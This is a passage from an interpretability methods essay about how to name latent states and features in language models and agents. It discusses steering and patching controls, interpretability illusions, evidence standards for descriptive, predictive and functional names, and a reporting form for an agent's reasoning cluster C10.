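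The other models were less consistent. Gemma-2-2B gave the clearest result of all at layer 14, with a rate of 83% for positive steering and 0% for negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, negative steering gave a significantly lower rate than the random control at 12 of the 15 layers, but it fell below the unsteered rate of 32% at only two, where it was 29% and 28%. At layer 6, for instance, the random direction raised the rate to 67% and negative steering raised it to 43%. This counts as a success for negative steering in the statistical test, although the model switched more than it did without steering. A report on steering should always include the unsteered rate next to the comparison with the control.

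Random directions also had large effects. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 14, they lowered the rate from 35% to 23% with a positive strength and raised it to 64% with a negative one. In Llama-3.2-3B at layer 10, they raised the rate from 54% to 75%, which wasn't detectably different from the 80% reached with positive steering. Because random directions can change the rate this much, a single comparison with noise is weak evidence. The p-values are also smaller than they should be, because the test treated individual steps from 100 lists as independent. A gap like the one between 7% and 32% would probably survive a stricter test, but some of the small differences might not.

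### "Exploration" or "change of topic"

The interventions give good support to a name such as "category switch", at least for the later layers of Gemma-2-9B. The direction predicts switches in categories left out of its training, and intervening on it can raise or lower their rate. These results leave open whether the name "exploration" is also justified.

The name "exploration" is correct almost by definition in the foraging sense, because Leckie and colleagues use the word for leaving one group of animals for another. Most readers will take it to mean choosing an option to gain information, as in the slot-machine games. But naming animals involves no reward to give up, and writing "octopus" gives the model no information it could use to choose better afterwards.

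The rival name "change of topic" fits nearly everything in the study. People change the subject when they are running out of things to say about it, so we would expect switches to become more common as fewer unused animals remain. The first word on a new subject is usually harder to predict, which would explain the lower probabilities. A direction for changing the subject would also raise the switch rate when added and lower it when subtracted.

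"Less predictable output" is another rival name, and may be the more worrying one. An animal picked at random will usually belong to a different category from the last one, so anything that makes the model's choices more random should increase switching. Steering in the opposite direction would make them more repetitive. The sample lists from layer 26 give some reason to suspect this. With negative steering, the first 21 names include only ten different animals, with "cow" and "goat" appearing repeatedly. With positive steering, "sloth" appears twice in the first eleven names. The unsteered list has no repeats in its first 18. The model was told to name different animals, so it should avoid repeats if it is searching well.

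Leckie and colleagues report how often the steered models switched categories, but not how many different animals they named, which would be the natural test of search. If steering a model out of a nearly exhausted category helps it find more new animals in the same number of tokens, "search" becomes a more plausible name. If the number stays the same or falls, the model is only moving between categories. Raising the unsteered model's temperature until its output is as unpredictable as the steered model's, and then comparing switch rates, would test the rival explanation that steering only adds randomness.

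Two more tests would separate exploration from a change of topic. The first adds the direction while the model writes an essay, where there is nothing to search for. If the model drifts off the subject, that supports the rival name, "category switch". The second adds the direction during a slot-machine game and checks whether the model picks the less-known machine more often. Leckie and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to ordinary text or to other search tasks. Until that is known, "category switch" is the better name, and "exploration" is a hypothesis that goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

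They also didn't ablate the direction, so its necessity is untested. Models might switch just as often without it.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted behaviour even if the state normally plays no part in it. One reason is that steering can create activations that never occur in ordinary runs. The network may respond to them consistently but in a way unrelated to how it usually works, much as pressing on a closed eye produces flashes without any light. The researcher can guard against this by using the smallest steering strength that has an effect and checking that the altered activations lie no further from real ones than real ones lie from each other.

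A subtler problem affects patches that replace only part of an activation. Suppose that two numbers, u and v, describe an agent's activations at some layer:

- u is 1 when the agent favours left and −1 when it favours right, but no later layer uses it.
- v is 0 in every ordinary run, but if it were ever 1, the later layers would choose left.

The agent's actual choice reaches the output by some other route. In a donor run where the agent favours left, (u, v) = (1, 0), and in a recipient run where it favours right, (u, v) = (−1, 0). Copying u from the donor to the recipient has no effect, because nothing uses it. Copying v has no effect either, because it is 0 in both runs. Copying both gives (1, 0), and the agent still goes right.

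Suppose a researcher searches for the single direction that works best and finds the diagonal, which mixes u and v equally. Replacing only the part of the recipient that lies along the diagonal gives (0, 1), and the agent goes left. This happens because the patch turns a difference in an unused number into a signal on a dormant pathway. But since the direction tracks the choice and changes it when patched, the researcher would naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the agent uses it to choose.

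Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how the earlier study trained and evaluated its patches. They disagree partly about what should count as an explanation when a network spreads information over many directions. Naming a state doesn't require settling this, because both sides accept that a successful patch needs further checks before it can support an explanation.

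One such check is to compare a partial patch with a full patch at the same place. If the partial patch has the larger effect, a dormant pathway is a likely cause. In the example, the partial patch changed the agent's move and the full patch did not. Dai and colleagues ran both kinds of patch. In the grid world, the full window gave 20.8% and the partial patches gave nothing, so there is no sign of the illusion there. Ablation also helps. In the example, setting u or v to zero in ordinary runs would leave every choice unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent uses either of them to choose.

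### Named for its trigger or for its effect

Even when an intervention works properly, the result may not match the name, because the inputs that trigger a state can differ from what the state causes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature, a small unit within a model, that responds mostly to text about bidding and business competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write "war". Someone who looked only at the triggering text would name the feature "bidding" and would not expect this effect. Phrases such as "bidding war" connect the trigger and the effect, but neither could be worked out from the other.

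One way to name a feature by its effect is to multiply its direction by the model's output matrix and list the words whose scores rise most. Another is to amplify the feature on a set of ordinary prompts and record which words' scores change. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of words into a short description.

Each name was tested by asking another language model which of three sets of text matched it. The model under study had written one set while the named feature was amplified, and the other two while randomly chosen features were amplified. Names based on effects did better on this test, while names based on triggering text were generally better for predicting what would trigger the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Names based on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

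The same test would suit latent states. A judge would read three sets of continuations, written while the model was steered towards C10, towards C9 and in a random direction, and say which set fits the name "decision". Guessing would be right a third of the time. The judge would also need to see the forced answers, because "decision" is about when a preference stops changing, and the text may not show this.

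Most names for latent states are based on the text where the states occur, so they describe what triggers the states. "Weighs moves" may describe when C10 appears, but an operator who plans to steer with C10 needs to know what adding it does. If both are known, the name can include both, as in "occurs while comparing moves, fixes the current favourite", but nobody has tested whether adding C10 has that effect.

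## Choosing, wording and revising a name

The table below gives the minimum evidence each kind of name should have before it is published. "Stable" means the state passed the earlier checks, including a typical overlap of at least 0.75 across refits.

| Grade | Minimum evidence | Controls | Result that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster identifier | The full procedure, its settings and the list of assignments | A rerun with the same seed | The rerun gives different assignments |
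| Descriptive label | A stable state; blind annotators agree with κ of at least 0.6 and find that the label fits at least half of the state's sentences | Sentences from the nearest states, at matched positions | The label fits the matched sentences about as often |
| Predictive label | A stable state; on new traces, the event is at least 1.5 times as common at the state as at matched steps | Position, trace length and confidence | The excess disappears on further traces |
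| Functional name | A stable state; inducing it produces the named behaviour, removing it weakens that behaviour, and a further test favours the name over its strongest rival | Directions fitted to scrambled state labels, edits of equal size, unrelated tasks | The scrambled directions work as well, or the rival predicts the results better |

These cut-offs are judgements, and other researchers could reasonably choose different ones. One half is a natural minimum for a descriptive label, because a label that fits fewer of a state's sentences is wrong about most of them. Someone who only wants to find examples could accept less. If 30% of a state's sentences mention the key and 1% of other sentences do, "mentions the key" is a poor summary of the state, but the state is still a good place to look for such sentences. The kappa cut-off of 0.6 is a convention. If annotators agree much less than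 that, they probably understand the label differently, and it is unclear whether the label fits.

The ratio of 1.5 suits a researcher who wants to know whether a state and an event are related. An operator needs the absolute rate. If a review costs c and catching a commitment saves m, pausing the agent at a state pays only when

P(commitment | state) > c/m

About 2% of C10 sentences are commitment points, as roughly estimated earlier. Reviewing C10 sentences would therefore be worthwhile only if catching a commitment point saved more than 50 times the effort of reviewing one sentence, even though C10 easily exceeds the ratio of 1.5.

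A functional name needs evidence from both inducing and removing the state, since either test can mislead on its own. Requiring both may be too strict if the network has a backup that takes over when the state is removed. A researcher who can demonstrate such a backup could reasonably rely on patches from ordinary runs and write that the state "can settle the choice". A sensible minimum for comparison is 19 scrambled directions, because if the state's direction were no better than they are, it would rank first among the twenty only one time in twenty. Asking for 99 would be reasonable before building a monitor on the result.

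### Claims and the evidence behind them

Three papers from 2026 propose broader standards for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort both methods and claims by the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes:

- **Association:** does A go with B? Probes give this kind of evidence, and "predicts" and "is decodable from" claim no more than that.
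- **Intervention:** does changing A change B, on average? Patching, ablation and steering address this, and suitable verbs include "mediates" and "influences".
- **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been? Joshi and colleagues place "computes", "performs" and "represents" here, along with phrases such as "the circuit", which suggest that a component is necessary or the only one of its kind.

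Joshi and colleagues then compared the level each claim's wording can suggest with the level its method reaches, for 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that can suggest a higher level than the method reaches (95% interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% and two levels for 12.4%. They present this as a finding about wording. One paper in the sample described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which went beyond its method, but several groups have replicated its results.

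The 53.5% figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations, and the fact-checking covered 43 claims. When seven models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on the level of a claim was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, which is below the minimum of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Their materials also classify "encodes", a very common verb, inconsistently. The annotators' instructions put it at the counterfactual level, but the checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. A probing paper that used the word would therefore be two levels too strong under the instructions but correct under the checklist.

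Under the annotators' instructions, even a successful steering experiment wouldn't justify "C10 computes the decision". That standard seems too strict for state names, since Joshi and colleagues themselves consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can also rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed, which has no equivalent in a medical trial, though Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun answers the counterfactual question. Their warning about "the" is easier to apply. C6 is also unusually common when the agent's preference changes, so "the revision state" would be wrong for C10 even if "a revision state" were right.

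In *Position* (a different paper despite the title), Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal claim. Researchers who use patching, for instance, assume that the copied activations don't act through a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu object that papers often report a good test score instead of stating such assumptions. They audited ten papers, chosen deliberately to cover four research areas. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so partially.

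Two people then coded 30 papers, using only abstracts and details such as titles and venues. They found no section on assumptions in any of the papers, but an abstract rarely reveals whether the main text has one, so this result adds little to the earlier finding of none in ten. They also counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26).

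The proposal doesn't depend on those counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

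Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that their proposal is premature, and reply that it only requires authors to state assumptions their experiments already depend on. They accept that the sections listing these assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check them for substance. Authors who avoid causal vocabulary would be exempt, so someone would have to list causal assumptions to call a state "decision" but not to call it "C10".

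Disclosure alone doesn't test a name. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks for a control that changes the identity of the variable and keeps the rest of the experiment as similar as possible. The paper's experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the same cue influenced the models' later explanations of their answers.

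In one model, a direction in the activations tracked the cue closely (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the cue named, and a comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this.

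The equivalent control for C10 is to shuffle the C10 labels among sentences at matched positions, then recompute the direction. The researcher should also measure how much each edit changes the activations, because removing two directions of equal length can change them by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh found such a difference in a fourth model, which had passed the test on one measure, and reported both the pass and the doubt about it. A failed test shows only that the claim is "not established" for the pathway tested.

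### Whether to name early

It can be reasonable to use functional names before all this evidence is available. Unlike "C10", a name such as "decision" is a hypothesis and gives researchers something to measure, such as when the preference settles. Numbers are also hard to remember, and a reader with twelve of them will soon confuse C10 with C11. Descriptive names don't avoid theory either, because "text weighing moves" already depends on a view of how weighing differs from listing.

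A pragmatic approach to interpretability, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others, gives some further support for naming a state early. Researchers who take this approach judge work by its success on well-chosen tasks, so an early name would be fine if it led to useful results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task doesn't show which of several explanations will hold in other settings.

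The main objection is that people remember a name after they forget its qualifications, and the name influences which tests they run. If everyone calls C10 "decision", researchers will measure it around commitment points, and few will check whether it is just as common when the agent rereads a difficult part of the map. The wording of a naming procedure can have a similar effect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) prompts a language model to identify the "precise cognitive function" that a group of sentences serves. The prompt also asks for a title precise enough that someone could recognise new examples, which would make a good descriptive label. But its wording presupposes that the sentences share a cognitive function, and the model is given only text.

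The first argument for early naming supports having a hypothesis, but a researcher can state a hypothesis in a sentence without naming the state after it. The argument that names help memory is stronger, but a plain descriptive label is as easy to remember as "decision". Every description does assume some theory, though some assume much less than others. For example, two annotators can check "mentions a direction" far more easily than "deliberates".

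One compromise is to print a provisional name beside the identifier, as in "C10 (decision?)". Readers can then see where the state came from and that the name is a guess.

### Provisional names in an Atari study

Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, used this compromise for clusters of human behaviour. They trained six networks to predict what people would do next in 20 Atari games. The networks differed in whether they received the part of the screen away from the player's gaze, a map of the gaze, and earlier moments of play. For each moment, they recorded the probability each network gave to the player's actual action. They ran k-means on these six probabilities and named the five clusters afterwards.

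They called the names "subjective heuristic labels" and marked two as especially tentative: C1, "Complex contextual decision", and C4, "Intent-driven decision". They also reported silhouette scores, which compare a point's average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means a point is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it is on a border. The average score was 0.10 for C1 and 0.08 for C4, compared with 0.59 for C3. A point that scores 0.10 is only 10% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Giving the scores next to the names was good practice because it let readers see which clusters were poorly separated.

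A high silhouette score doesn't justify a cluster's name. Krauss and Yairi named C3 "Focus decides/ Obvious choice" because its actions were easy to predict even without the periphery. But they acknowledge that they had no network that received only the periphery, so the periphery might also have been enough to predict those actions. "Predictable from the focus region" would have been a safer name.

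"Intent-driven" goes further beyond the data, since none of the six numbers measures intent. The name rests on C4's unusual profile, in which the networks predicted better without the periphery. K-means grouped the moments by these predictions, so it may have collected moments at which the networks without the periphery did better by chance. One could test this by retraining the networks with new seeds and checking whether the same moments keep this profile.

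Krauss and Yairi describe the clusters as coarse regimes that may not be clear behavioural modes. In their conclusion, though, they write that some clusters capture "more complex, intent-driven, or noisy decision regimes", without the identifiers or the word "tentative". The two tentative names cover 27% of all moments. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a name can lose its identifier and caveat even within one careful paper.

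A better provisional name includes its own limits. "C4 (better predicted without periphery)" is clumsy, but someone who copies only the words in brackets still makes a claim that the data support. Researchers can also keep names out of their tests so that the wording can't affect the results. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses short descriptive labels to inspect groups of tokens, but withholds them from some of its classifiers for this reason.

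### A reporting form for C10

Authors can print a short form where a state first appears so that readers can check its name against the evidence. This example uses the results of Okcu and colleagues.

| Item | Entry for C10 |
|---|---|
| Construction | gpt-oss-20b on one grid layout; layer 15 activations averaged over each sentence; 25,000 sampled sentences reduced to 100 dimensions, which kept 77.84% of the variance, and scaled to equal length; mini-batch k-means with 12 clusters |
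| Stability | Other clustering methods tried; no refits reported across seeds, halves of the data or layers |
| Observed associations | 14.0% of commitment sentences against 5.9% of position-matched controls; 1.64 times as common at changes of preferred move, with an excess for both better and worse moves |
| Interventions on this state | None; the published edits had other targets |
| Rival names still standing | "Revision", "rising confidence", "listing of options", "difficult place on this map" |
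| Permitted wording | "C10 was more common at commitment sentences than at position-matched sentences from the same decisions" |
| Wording not yet permitted | "C10 predicts commitment", "C10 settles the move", "the decision state" |

C10 therefore keeps its identifier for now. Giving it even a predictive label would first require new trajectories and a few refits, but no intervention on the model.

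The permitted sentence is in the past tense because it reports what happened in one set of traces, while "C10 marks commitment" would also be a claim about the next set. The sentence mentions the controls because a label depends on the comparison used to choose it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to represent honesty, though the label "formality" would fit equally well if the honest texts in the comparison were also the formal ones.

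### Narrowing, splitting and withdrawing

A researcher should narrow a name when it holds only under some of the conditions tested. If C10 turned out to be more common at commitment in grid worlds but not in maths problems, "commitment-associated" should become "commitment-associated in grid worlds". A researcher can also narrow a name by replacing a broad word with a more exact one, as when "category switch" replaces "exploration" in the animal-naming study.

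A state can be split when it contains two groups of steps that behave differently. For example, some C10 sentences might come at final changes of preference and others at earlier ones, and the two groups might have measurably different activations. The two groups should reappear in new data before they get separate names, because a model with too many states can divide one real state in two.

Researchers should withdraw a name if they get a result that its author had agreed would rule it out, or if the state breaks up on refitting. Further training of the model suspends every label until someone repeats the tests, because the new activations may not fall into the old clusters. A state that loses its functional name can still keep its descriptive label, which rests on a separate claim.

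An intervention that has no effect counts against the name only if the method was known to work at that site. Otherwise the name is unestablished, and the researcher should stop using it without claiming that the state lacks the function it implies.

Old names are worth keeping on record. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a procedure for renaming features inside a model. It keeps the label that first led to each feature to record its origin, and retains the new name only while activation patterns and later analyses support it. The procedure often replaced broad genre labels with names for specific narrative operations, and discarded candidates that mainly reflected formatting. For a latent state, an entry such as "C10, formerly 'decision', withdrawn after refitting" would let readers of an earlier paper trace the name.
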